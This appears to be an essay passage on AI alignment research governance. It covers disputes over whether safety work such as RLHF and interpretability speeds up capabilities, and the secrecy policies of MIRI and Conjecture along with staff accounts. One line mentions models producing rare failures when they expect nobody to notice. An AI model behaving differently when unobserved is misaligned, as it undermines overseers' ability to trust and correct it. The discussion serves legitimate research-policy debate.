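Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to using the distinction between alignment and capabilities research to decide what society should allow. In a forum exchange about whether the two are in a race, he said that the distinction can help an individual choose a project. But even people in the safety community disagree about which work belongs on which side, and often the same people do both. He argued that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove that their work had no capabilities externalities. He compared this to asking renewable energy researchers to prove that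 their research emits no carbon.

The wind turbine comparison is a good argument against demanding zero spillover, since people build turbines expecting them to prevent more emissions than their construction causes. But engineers can estimate a turbine's emissions fairly well, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how much an alignment paper advances capabilities. And if Soares is right about serial time, a project can do more good than harm by the obvious measure and still make things worse overall.

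In the same exchange, someone pointed out that solving alignment too early would do no harm, while building powerful AI too early could be disastrous. It therefore seems needlessly risky to advance capabilities without a much larger gain for alignment, unless people know that alignment is the easier problem. Ngo replied that he disputed only that anyone knows which problem is easier. His position allows spillover objections, but anyone who makes one has to compare the spillover with the benefit.

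Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) explains why the comparison is difficult. Research often matters in unexpected areas, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because someone who expects alignment to be very hard will see little value in most current methods. Much machine learning research is also on narrow applications that Ngo would count as neither alignment nor capabilities, so he considers the popular head counts of the two camps very misleading. That weakens both the ten-to-one argument against Leake and Leake's own claim about how badly alignment researchers are outnumbered.

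Ngo proposes two scales for sorting research by what it studies instead of by its predicted effects. One runs from average performance to the worst case, meaning rare failures, especially those a model might produce when it expects nobody to notice. The other runs from engineering, through the study of a system's behaviour, to the study of what happens inside it. Training larger models on more data is at the capabilities end of both scales. *Agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions, is at the alignment end. Human feedback and most other current safety methods fall in between.

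A later reviewer of *Defining alignment research* liked the idea but wanted different scales. A study of a model's internals can still be superficial, for instance if it finds only that changing a setting improves the score, so the reviewer preferred to ask whether research explains the underlying mechanism. They also wanted to separate methods that work only if people can tolerate some failures from methods that have to work the first time. And since AI has to be aligned with somebody, they thought researchers should also study people and what they want.

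Another critic preferred to judge by the researcher's goal, so that anyone who wakes up thinking about how to make AI aligned is doing alignment research. Ngo answered that a team could then train the most powerful model in the world and call it alignment research because they planned to study it. He also worried that funders would favour people who express the right beliefs. He cited Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, whose work he thought had done more for alignment than almost anyone's, even though readers can't tell from Olah's papers how much of his motive is curiosity. A third participant then said that Olah's work was approximately irrelevant to alignment. People in the field can't agree about one of its best-known researchers, so a group can't expect a definition to settle a dispute about the planning project.

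Ngo's scales also leave open whether the research he favours advances capabilities. He puts MIRI's agent foundations work in the corner of his scheme that he calls alignment, but notes that MIRI thought the work might advance capabilities and kept it secret partly for that reason.

### Human feedback and the release of ChatGPT

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is unusually detailed because both sides offered numbers. Christiano defended his decision to work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to build a simple method before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a person judge them, use the same parts. He did not count every improvement to RLHF as progress in alignment.

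Christiano also thought developers would have adopted RLHF or something similar anyway. In his view, if safety researchers avoided useful methods, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush ahead once they saw what it could do. His "wild" guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

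Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had trouble reconciling this with the success of ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was mostly responsible, because he saw it as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that the public hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could have had about the same success by training the model on examples of good conversations.

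The evidence was messy. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest improvement, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users and, according to one outside guess, had not gone through RLHF. If that guess was right, he argued, the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a commercial product.

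As the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* continued, the gap between Habryka's and Christiano's numbers shrank. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI might have come one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the effect was larger, because more of the new money would go directly to AGI and because the release might have intensified the race between companies. Both estimates include not just the earlier research but also OpenAI's decision to release a product, a decision Christiano thought people could reasonably call very destructive.

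With the invented range of serial lengths above, losing four weeks would lower the chance of finishing in time by about a quarter of a percentage point. RLHF was worth that loss if it raised the chance of alignment by more than that. Christiano thinks it prepared the way for methods that might work, while people who think his whole approach is a dead end see almost no benefit.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply also limits his own defence, because the more certain it is that others would soon have done the same work, the less harm he did by doing it and the less alignment gained from having it early.

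### Interpretability

The strongest argument for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models, is also the reason to worry about it. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah hopes that better tools would let developers design models deliberately, by understanding why they work and how to improve them, instead of trying one technique after another. Developers might then also understand how their models fail, but knowing how to improve a model lets them make it more capable.

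Soares supports interpretability research, though he objects to much other safety work. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly advance capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expects that if the research succeeds well enough to matter for safety, it will find serious capability improvements first, and he wants researchers to start keeping their work private before it finds them. He suggested sharing it across organisations with people who promise not to use it to advance capabilities. He left the choice to the researchers, and he thought publishing direct capabilities work was a much bigger problem.

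In the strongest reply to Soares's post, a commenter argued that interpretability may be more like a set of tools than a single discovery. Cars and software libraries became good because huge numbers of people used them, complained and made small improvements, and a closed group can't easily reproduce that. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months early in exchange for a world where anyone could look inside their models and routinely did. Soares's argument about serial time is a reason not to make that trade if somebody would have used the six months for slow theoretical work.

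At the time there was little sign of spillover. One commenter had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to better language models, both from the same laboratory within a few months, and another knew of no track record of this. But the first commenter had also heard that this might change, because as models become more expensive to train, developers can't afford as much trial and error and may look to interpretability for ideas. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) lists several others who doubt that the field is entirely harmless.

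### Attempts to measure spillover

Researchers can measure part of the effect with the general tests that *X-Risk Analysis* recommends. But Christiano and Habryka argued mostly about how much money ChatGPT attracted and what other companies would have done without RLHF, which these tests would not measure. To use a mathematical model such as Gan's (2026), someone still has to supply the amount of spillover for a particular project. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) covers how AI systems might speed up research in general, not how much one alignment project brings forward the date of dangerous AI. Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the second question for interpretability, human feedback or any other major direction.

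People can at least ask more than one person for an estimate. In 2023 a grantmaker who wanted to fund better tests of what language models can do expected the work to speed up AI somewhat, so she asked 47 senior people in the field whether it would still be good on balance. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. The grantmaker had chosen whom to ask and the replies weren't anonymous, so one reader said an independent party should have run the survey. The survey measured opinion rather than actual spillover, but it showed the plan to people who could have told her to stop.

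### One standard for a rival and another for oneself

Almost every direction in these disputes has some spillover. Ngo adds the example of AI critics, models that help people find mistakes in other models' answers. One study found that such critics could spot hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, so a developer could use them to supervise a model or to produce better data for training a stronger one. A group that asks only whether a project advances capabilities will nearly always answer yes, so the outcome depends on which projects it asks about.

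Suppose the lead who stopped the planning project is working on AI critics. The lead might truthfully say that planning research could help companies build stronger models, but never ask whether research on critics could do the same. The objection would then remove a competing project and leave the lead's own untouched, even though nobody had lied or withheld evidence. A junior colleague may find it awkward to raise the comparison, because doing so can seem like admitting that safety work is dangerous.

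Exceptions can arise in real debates. Soares was more positive about agent foundations, the kind of research MIRI was known for, even when it might advance capabilities. He argued that the work was more serial, that its success would help alignment more, and that mainstream researchers would be less likely to notice a leak. But he also warned that unusual research could shorten timelines a great deal if it shortened them at all, and he supported interpretability, which is much less closely tied to MIRI. When asked what was still good to publish, Leake named several theoretical subjects, including work on agency. Another commenter immediately asked why those wouldn't make small contributions to capabilities too.

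Such exceptions are only weak evidence that someone is protecting an agenda. People who believe that alignment needs slow theoretical work will tend to choose theory for themselves and to object when others give up time for experiments, and their belief may have led to both. Colleagues can reasonably expect the person making the exception to explain it, as Soares did, so that they can check whether the reasons also apply to other projects.

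People defending their own projects have the same temptation. One reader of Soares's argument noted that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a motivated person can reach almost any conclusion about the balance. A more recent dispute concerns proposals to speed up the AI skills that alignment research needs, such as reasoning about questions with no clear answer. A critic noticed that supporters often describe this work as quite tractable and neglected by the big companies, but when asked about spillover, they may say that outsiders can hardly advance capabilities because the companies have already found all the easy improvements. If the same skills are useful for both kinds of research, it is hard to see how both claims could be true.

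## Secrecy rules and who may judge a direction: MIRI and Conjecture

In the invented dispute over the planning project, the lead alone decided what was dangerous and who could hear about it. An organisation can instead write down who makes these decisions and how a colleague can challenge them. MIRI announced a secrecy policy in 2018, and Conjecture published a much more detailed one in 2022. Written rules show what options a researcher who disagreed had on paper, but not how people behaved.

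### MIRI's reasons for keeping research internal

In 2017 MIRI started a research programme to find a new way to build AI that people could understand and align from the start. It hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train today's neural networks. In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon, and that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction to worries about openness that Axios had seen.

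Under a default like this, a result stays internal unless someone argues for releasing it. Nobody has to claim that the result is hazardous, so a researcher who wants to publish may have no such claim to rebut. Soares didn't say who would decide or what a researcher could do if refused.

MIRI may have been more flexible than the announcement suggests. At least one researcher who joined later agreed with MIRI that his work would be public by default. Someone who replied to his news understood the policy to mean that if everyone working on a project thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without any bureaucracy. On that reading, the researchers have most of the control, though they can skip the bureaucracy only if none of them has doubts.

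Soares begins his argument about danger with "deconfusion", his term for working on a subject until people can think about it without constantly talking nonsense. He thought it was very hard to predict what such work would lead to, and gave interval arithmetic and probability theory as two contrasting possibilities. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps track of a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a number is between 4 and 9, its square root is between 2 and 3. This tells users how large their errors could be, but it won't make the calculations inside a neural network any faster. Probability theory isn't enough on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning.

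Soares wanted to spread MIRI's results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic. If they were like probability theory, he was much less sure that publishing them would do good, because it might help people build more powerful AI. He couldn't tell in advance which they would be, since it might take years to see where an insight leads. He wrote that many insights close to alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and he therefore favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

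Almost no result could pass that test if it were taken literally. To prove that an insight is harmless, you would have to know what other people will do with it over the next ten years, before they have seen it. MIRI's stated ground for release was easier to meet, since an expected safety benefit could be enough. But if the lead in the planning dispute adopted the phrase as a standard, they would never have to identify a danger, only point out that the researcher hadn't proved there was none.

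Soares also acknowledged that the danger depends on how soon AGI arrives. If it is only a few years away, a new theory has little time to influence capabilities research, so the best reason for hiding it is weaker. People at MIRI disagreed about when to expect AGI, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

The other reasons for the policy would apply even to harmless research. Soares thought MIRI would make faster progress if its researchers spent less time writing for outsiders and didn't feel "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". Few machine learning researchers used the theories MIRI had published, and people who had read its papers often misunderstood what they were for. He mentioned startup founders who find it easier to concentrate while their companies are secret, although he didn't consider focus a major reason on its own. He wanted MIRI's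 researchers to worry less about making ideas persuasive or easy to defend, even in their public work.

Because MIRI gave both kinds of reasons, an outsider can't tell whether an unpublished result is dangerous or just a half-finished idea that nobody wanted to write up. The wish to avoid justifying intuitions is more troubling than the fear of leaks, because the questions that MIRI's researchers found distracting could have been the ones that exposed a mistake. Working on an idea for a while before defending it isn't sinister, and Soares was open about these motives. He wrote that he was explaining how he thought about the decision and didn't expect to convince every rational person.

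One of Soares's own examples partly weakens his argument. He compared MIRI's current research to the journals of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could express it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced it to a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could ignore the journals and wait for the equations, but he also noted that Maxwell invented the mathematics by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shared his notes only with colleagues in the same building, one of them would have had to work out the equations.

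### Whether closed rooms help people think

Soares's strongest reply to the charge that secrecy narrows thought is that publishing can narrow it too. Many MIRI researchers knew that an insight about alignment might also advance capabilities, and they tended to shy away from such insights unless they had first spent time considering the possible consequences. He argued that researchers who look only for ideas they could safely share with everybody give up a huge number of ideas that are only probably safe.

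MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone understood that no idea would be shared outside without a lengthy process and everyone's support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. Some of their fears about particular ideas later seemed paranoid or silly to them. Postponing the question of danger until someone wanted to share an idea widely still helped, because colleagues could discuss it first.

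On this account, MIRI's policy does the opposite of what the lead did to the planning project. Because the policy forbids publication, there is less reason to prevent discussion. A researcher who suspects that an idea is dangerous can tell the person at the next desk, who may know why it won't work. It is unclear how far MIRI lived up to this, since Jessica Taylor's account of her time there describes earlier secrecy among colleagues.

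The evidence for freer thinking comes from the researchers' own accounts. Soares gave no numbers and described no comparison with an open retreat. Several days away with a few colleagues could help people think whether or not they kept the results secret. MIRI noted in 2020 that small retreats had often produced unusually good conversations, and that much of their energy presumably came from being new and short.

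Private discussion also addresses only part of Millidge's complaint. He worried mainly about testing ideas, and a closed group can make people freer to suggest ideas while leaving fewer people able to spot the bad ones. Soares expected to lose scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers. He also expected more trouble attracting staff and money, fewer chances to speed up other people's work, and the everyday burden of keeping secrets. He called these drawbacks substantial but still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. One reader of the announcement, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had.

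### What became of MIRI's programme

Despite the speed-up, MIRI was disappointed with the project's concrete results in December 2019, though it reported steady progress. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported less concrete progress than expected. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

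MIRI's leaders deserve credit for giving up on their own ideas and announcing it. Their programme was secret, so few outsiders could criticise it, and they could have gone on calling it promising for years. Secrecy evidently didn't stop them from changing their minds, although it took three years, and the people who judged the programme included those who had thought of it.

Soares didn't know why it had failed. He considered mistakes in how MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. If the theory was wrong, other researchers should avoid it, but if MIRI had merely carried out the work badly, they might want to try again. Because MIRI had kept the technical details internal, people who read the announcement couldn't tell which to do.

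They also can't tell whether secrecy helped or hurt. Soares had expected the policy to make research faster, but he later said the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. It might have moved even more slowly in public, and there was no public version of the programme to compare it with.

Readers could not judge the hidden research by the published part either. In 2020 MIRI pointed to new public work on the mathematics of agents and on reasoning about a world that fits none of the reasoner's hypotheses, but warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Most of its other projects were also nondisclosed by default.

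The loss of funding that Soares had feared was not severe, at least among large donors. In 2020, MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million and received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and roughly $2 million from other supporters. In an online discussion about donating to MIRI, two participants viewed its secrecy differently, and neither could point to the research to settle the matter. One wasn't worried that MIRI would abuse its secrecy and expected that people there were working much as before, with more focus. The other replied that MIRI might be silent because it had nothing worth publishing, because its researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and didn't want anyone to find out.

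In 2023 MIRI changed its priorities again, putting more effort into persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while politicians and the public had become more willing to listen. In late 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team wrote, in reply to a post by the forum user Roko, that MIRI had a new technical governance team and was still doing some alignment research, though much less than before.

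### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture is a for-profit company in London that Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in late 2021. It published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) partly so that others could hold it to the rules, and partly in the hope that other organisations would adopt similar rules and find it easier to share secrets with each other.

The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI capabilities. It explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company, so a manager can't properly use it to hide a failed experiment or a complaint. It is otherwise broad. Conjecture's examples include code, techniques and theories that make it faster to train a neural network, and even the fact that Conjecture is interested in a training technique somebody else has already published, since that news might draw attention to the technique. An employee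 therefore can't get an idea released just by finding it in an old paper.

Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. A private project is open to one or more groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a public project. Conjecture chose to classify whole projects because people find it hard to keep track of many separate secrets, and it accepted that this would make more material secret than necessary.

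An "infohazard coordinator" has access to every secret and private project. Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the coordinator when the company published the policy. The coordinator and the project's leader decide each new project's level together, and the table shows who must agree to change it.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | Anyone can ask, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal |
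| Make an existing project secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |
| Move a project from secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Move a project from private to public | Every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |

Conjecture made secrecy much easier to start than to end. Under its rules, a new project should begin as a secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities, and one member can then block its release. This makes sense if a leak is much worse than a delay. But some secret projects will be harmless, and the rules make them slow to release.

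A commenter noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them has to agree. If each member of a five-person project had an independent 90 percent chance of approving the release of a harmless result, all five would approve it 59 percent of the time. With 30 members, all of them would approve it about 4 percent of the time.

The policy's levels control who may know about a project, but a secret project can still go ahead. In one of Conjecture's examples, an employee working on a public project thinks of an experiment that might also improve capabilities. The company suggests starting a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the experiment is, and making it public if it turns out to be safe. That is a better response than the lead gave to the planning researcher, and it partly answers Millidge's complaint that nobody tests ideas they think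 are dangerous.

### How likely people are to keep a secret

Conjecture justified its small lists by calculating the chance that everyone in a group keeps the company's secrets. For $n$ people, this is $q^n$, where $q$ is each person's chance of keeping them. For 30 people, it is 74 percent when $q$ is 99 percent, 21 percent when $q$ is 95 percent, and 4 percent when $q$ is 90 percent. Conjecture concluded that its secrets would leak if it told them to everyone in the company. The table also includes groups of five and six people.

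| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | All of 5 people do | All of 6 people do | All of 30 people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 74% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 53% | 4% |

The formula is correct only if people leak independently. If they tend to fail together, perhaps because they all learned the same bad habits, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than in the table. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or nobody does, and each person is 95 percent reliable, the secrets are safe 95 percent of the time however many people know them. The real chance could also be lower, if people take less care with a secret when they know 30 colleagues share it. Conjecture chose its percentages for illustration and hadn't measured anyone's reliability.

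The calculation also treats every leak alike. An employee who tells their partner about a project has broken secrecy, but the partner may not understand the information or know anyone who could use it. Conjecture answered that each additional person told still creates another opportunity for the information to spread.

For a group considering a second opinion, the difference between five and six people matters more than the figures for 30. If each person is 95 percent reliable, a sixth reader raises the chance of a leak by about 4 percentage points, or about 1 point if each is 99 percent reliable. That increase may be too much for an idea that could lead to catastrophe. But the 30-person figures are a much weaker argument against telling one careful reviewer than against telling the whole company.

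### A dissenter under Conjecture's rules

A hypothetical dispute involving Ana, an invented Conjecture researcher, illustrates how the written rules fit together and what they offer someone who disagrees.

Suppose Ana, a researcher at Conjecture, proposes a project on how models plan. She and the coordinator discuss what information it would produce, where that information already exists, who knows it and who should. Ana thinks the project is harmless, and the coordinator disagrees. Conjecture didn't specify whose view prevails, but its policy is that anything that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret, so the coordinator's view is easier to defend. Ana can still do the research if the project is made secret.

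Ana's position is worse if the coordinator wants to drop the project because of something in another project that Ana isn't allowed to know about. The policy has no separate procedure for this, so a coordinator who is also the chief executive can treat it as an ordinary decision about what the company works on. If Ana asks directly what is going on, staff should admit that they are following a policy that hides things and explain why they follow it, but that doesn't tell her the reason for this decision.

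To learn the reason, Ana has to get onto the other project's list. Somebody already on the project would have to propose her, but ideally she wouldn't know that the project existed, let alone who worked on it. If someone did propose her, the project leader would discuss it and the other members could object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides, and he can veto her even if nobody does. He is supposed to use the veto only if he has private information showing that adding her would be a bad idea, but she couldn't check that either.

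If he lets her in and she concludes that the secret is harmless, she can propose releasing it, but every other member and the coordinator must agree before it can even become private. Conjecture consults the trusted outsiders only when all the members want to make a private project public. The outsiders can block that release, but they can't overrule a coordinator or a colleague who wants to keep something secret. Conjecture was still considering whom to ask, and named Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers as possibilities.

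Ana could also propose adding an outsider to the secret project, since the lists can include people from other organisations. She would need the same approvals, and the coordinator could veto this too, so he would in effect decide whether anyone independent could review his judgement.

Ana has some protection if she complains. Everyone at Conjecture discusses the policy at a quarterly meeting, and employees can suggest changes at any time. Conjecture promised that nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith, with an exception for particularly serious leaks. In separate advice that accompanied the policy, the company also named two colleagues who had offered to listen to people who would rather not go to its leaders. Ana can tell them, or the meeting, that the rules are unfair, but she can't describe the secret to anyone who isn't on its list, so she can't show them that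 it's harmless.

If she asked a friend at another organisation about the secret, the coordinator would judge whether she had leaked it intentionally. If he decided she had, Conjecture would dismiss her immediately. The other people who knew the secret could see how he reached his verdict. If the coordinator, who was also Conjecture's chief executive, leaked something himself, Gabriel Alfour, another founder, would judge him, perhaps with outside help. Conjecture made no such arrangement for disputes about whether the coordinator had wrongly called something dangerous.

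### Critics of the policy and Conjecture's change of agenda

Some early readers worried that the policy would be slow. One opposed requiring consensus in any organisation that needed to move quickly, and expected that a question to outside reviewers could take months when it should take days. The same commenter thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if he alone knew everything, because he would have nobody to discuss it with. They suggested giving a second person access to every secret, and wanted the coordinator to promise quick answers, such as a reply within two days when a team asks to add a collaborator.

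A second person with full access would help Ana more than most of the policy's safeguards do. She could ask them to check the coordinator's judgement without making a leak more likely, because they would already know the secret. But they would still be a colleague, and might work under the coordinator.

In 2023 anonymous critics of Conjecture made a similar point about power. They thought Conjecture's secrecy policy was a fairly standard way to separate projects, similar to those in hedge funds and classified research. But they noted that only the chief executive could see all of the company's work, which would make it harder for employees to question its strategy or notice if it was contributing to the risk from AI. They weren't sure how serious this was in practice. As far as they knew, Conjecture's leaders could also abandon the policy at any time. Conjecture called the wider critique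 a hit piece that relied on outdated and selective information. It declined to respond point by point but offered to debate its strategy with anyone.

The company had also told employees that access to a secret was no sign of status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. Millidge complained in a 2023 essay that secrecy was becoming a mark of importance, but he didn't say which organisations he had in mind.

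By then Conjecture had changed direction. It had spent most of 2022 on interpretability and more conceptual questions about alignment, and had published much of this work. Late in the year it turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that have limited abilities and reason in a humanlike way. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change. In its reply to the critics, the company agreed that its research output had been weak.

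Outsiders could debate the first agenda because they had read some of it. The critics thought the published research fell below the standard of a workshop paper, while another commenter thought it unfair to apply that standard to results Conjecture had called preliminary. The critics could say little about cognitive emulation except that it looked extremely ambitious, because Conjecture was withholding the details under its secrecy policy. People had asked for a concrete research plan but, according to the critics, hadn't received one by mid-2023. The plan may have contained something dangerous, or it may not have been very detailed yet. The critics suggested that if Conjecture had specific hazards in mind, it could show the details to a few trusted outside researchers.

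### Whether the policies are still in force

Conjecture still had its 2022 policy online in August 2026, though this doesn't show that employees still follow it. An edited version, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), was on the company's site in December 2024, with the same date at the top but a few changes. It replaces most of the names in the coordinator's order of succession with job titles. It also omits the list of possible outside reviewers, although a later paragraph still refers to that list. Release still requires a strong majority of trusted outsiders, but employees couldn't learn from this version who those outsiders were.

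The best evidence for MIRI is older. Most of its research was still nondisclosed by default in December 2020. After the 2017 programme failed, a staff member said MIRI was making a push to share more of its thinking, because it had become less sure of the best way forward and its leaders had more time to explain their views. This push concerned MIRI's general picture of the problem and wasn't a decision to publish the old technical research. MIRI may have kept the rule, dropped it, or had less and less research to apply it to as its alignment work shrank.

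## What researchers have reported about discouraged questions and projects

MIRI's and Conjecture's written policies don't show how often researchers kept questions to themselves or gave up on projects, so that evidence has to come from people who were there. Jessica Taylor and Thomas Kwa described working under MIRI's secrecy about five years apart, and LessWrong users have described pressure to keep quiet on a public forum.

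### Taylor's account of MIRI

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018. She wrote about that time in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and shared a social circle with MIRI. She recalled that in early 2017 the leaders of both organisations began to expect human-level AI sooner, and MIRI became very secretive about its research. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them.

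People at MIRI told Taylor and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. The stated reason was that someone with a secret project might reveal its existence by refusing to answer. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

This arrangement depends on the executive noticing whenever one researcher knows something that would help another. If Taylor had known why a method would fail while a colleague was secretly trying it, she could have saved the colleague months of work, but only if the executive realised her knowledge was relevant. A researcher who doubted that a secret project was worth doing would have had even less chance to object, since they might not have known it existed.

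Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. People she doesn't name discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about this in the rationalist community around LessWrong would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She later did forecasting work that she considers similar to the post she had planned, and she invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

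Taylor knew the reason, so she could argue with it, unlike the researcher with the planning project. The reason has some basis, since a discussion of when AI will arrive can easily become a discussion of what is still missing, which could help someone build it. But Taylor thought human-level AI was further away than MIRI's leaders did, so her post would presumably have argued for later dates, which seems unlikely to make anyone hurry.

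The discouraged post would also have challenged the belief of MIRI's leaders that human-level AI was probably coming soon. Taylor reports "quite a lot of effort" to persuade her that this belief was right and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. One person in the community told her that to doubt short timelines she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would reject that way of arguing. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that a short forecast weakens the case for hiding new theory, which is a reason to doubt that the leaders were protecting their forecast.

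### Limits that people can't discuss

Taylor's most general point was that people don't have freedom of speech if they can't speak about an institution and its limits on speech. Suppose a researcher wants to change a rule against asking about projects because they think it does more harm than good. The best evidence would be helpful conversations that the rule prevented, but the researcher can't identify any without knowing what colleagues are working on. If the researcher also can't mention the rule in public, outsiders who have seen similar rules fail can't offer advice, and donors don't know there is anything to ask about.

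At least one researcher who was funded but not employed by MIRI learned of the rule from Taylor's post. They said the internal secrecy concerned them more than anything else in Taylor's account, partly because they hadn't known about it. They found it extreme to send people through an executive just to hide the existence of secret projects. They accepted that MIRI might need to keep some technical work secret, but wanted it to be open about its management and broad plans. They also thought MIRI was overconfident that it could stay on course without outside criticism.

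Taylor said that, apart from concerns about hazards, executives socially discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, though nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A researcher in that position who kept quiet about a rule might have been worried about helping AI developers, embarrassing their employer, or both, and years later it is hard to tell which.

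### How people responded to Taylor

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, and that he had valued her research. But he felt she had misunderstood him in a few places. For example, she had described a plan for the future of AI as something he said was necessary, when he had offered it as his best concrete idea so far and didn't have much confidence in it. He remembered regular miscommunication between them before she left. He was also reluctant to comment, in case a reply from a former employer discouraged others from criticizing.

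Soares's reply didn't mention the discouraged blog post or the rule against asking about projects. It supports Taylor's honesty, but it also gives readers a reason to be careful with her summaries of what other people meant. The rule is easier to remember than a conversation about strategy, so miscommunication is less likely to explain her account of it.

Other people argued about whether the rule was reasonable. One commenter said it seemed "nuts" to keep secrets inside MIRI, because people who work there already understand the danger. The commenter argued that if MIRI wanted careful people to stay ahead of everyone else, it should have let them talk to each other without asking permission. Others replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely keep internal secrets. Even trustworthy people sometimes slip, so these organisations tell each person only what they need for their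 own work, and may forbid employees to admit that a project exists. The first commenter admitted to not having thought much about organisational design. Another defender of the rule said that once a group discovers it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start making rules.

A third view was that internal secrecy can be right for some organisations but a mistake for a small research group. One commenter thought it was hard to hire only people whom everyone trusts, and imagined researchers who trust each other but don't share everything with engineers or office staff. On balance, the commenter favoured openness inside the group, with people hearing about whatever they had the time and interest to follow.

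Taylor replied that the comparison with classified work didn't account for what was odd about the rule. She accepted that colleagues might need to keep the content of some projects from each other, but said the rule against asking hid only who had a secret project, and nobody could work out an AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say they were working on something secret without saying more. She thought this would have been better in every way, and inferred that the rule had some other purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them. She acknowledged that people might have copied the behaviour from each other without it serving anyone's interests.

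Taylor's alternative looks better, at least for a group where many people have secrets and a refusal reveals little. Her inference about motive is much weaker, because people who are worried and in a hurry also make bad rules. Someone in the discussion suggested that researchers might prefer a blanket rule because it is tiring to keep track of exactly what they may say. Taylor answered that the rule was mandatory. That shows researchers hadn't each chosen it for convenience, but the people who imposed it could have done so for the same reason.

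Many of the replies disputed other parts of her post, especially her comparison of MIRI and CFAR with Leverage Research, an organisation in the same circles, which a former member had just criticised. One commenter who had spoken to many people about Leverage thought the secrecy there was drastically worse. The commenter also believed that some of MIRI's leaders had underestimated the downsides of their secrecy, and thought it plausible that MIRI had controlled information more tightly than they had realised. A former CFAR employee noted that people from MIRI and CFAR had joined the discussion to work out what was true, while Leverage's employees had mostly defended its reputation in similar threads.

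Another commenter argued that Taylor had belonged to a circle around a former head of MIRI who regarded it as corrupt, and that this influence explained much of her hostility. The commenter admitted lacking hard evidence for all of this, and later added that the former head disagreed. Even if it were true, Taylor could be hostile to MIRI and still correctly remember having to ask an executive about her colleagues' work.

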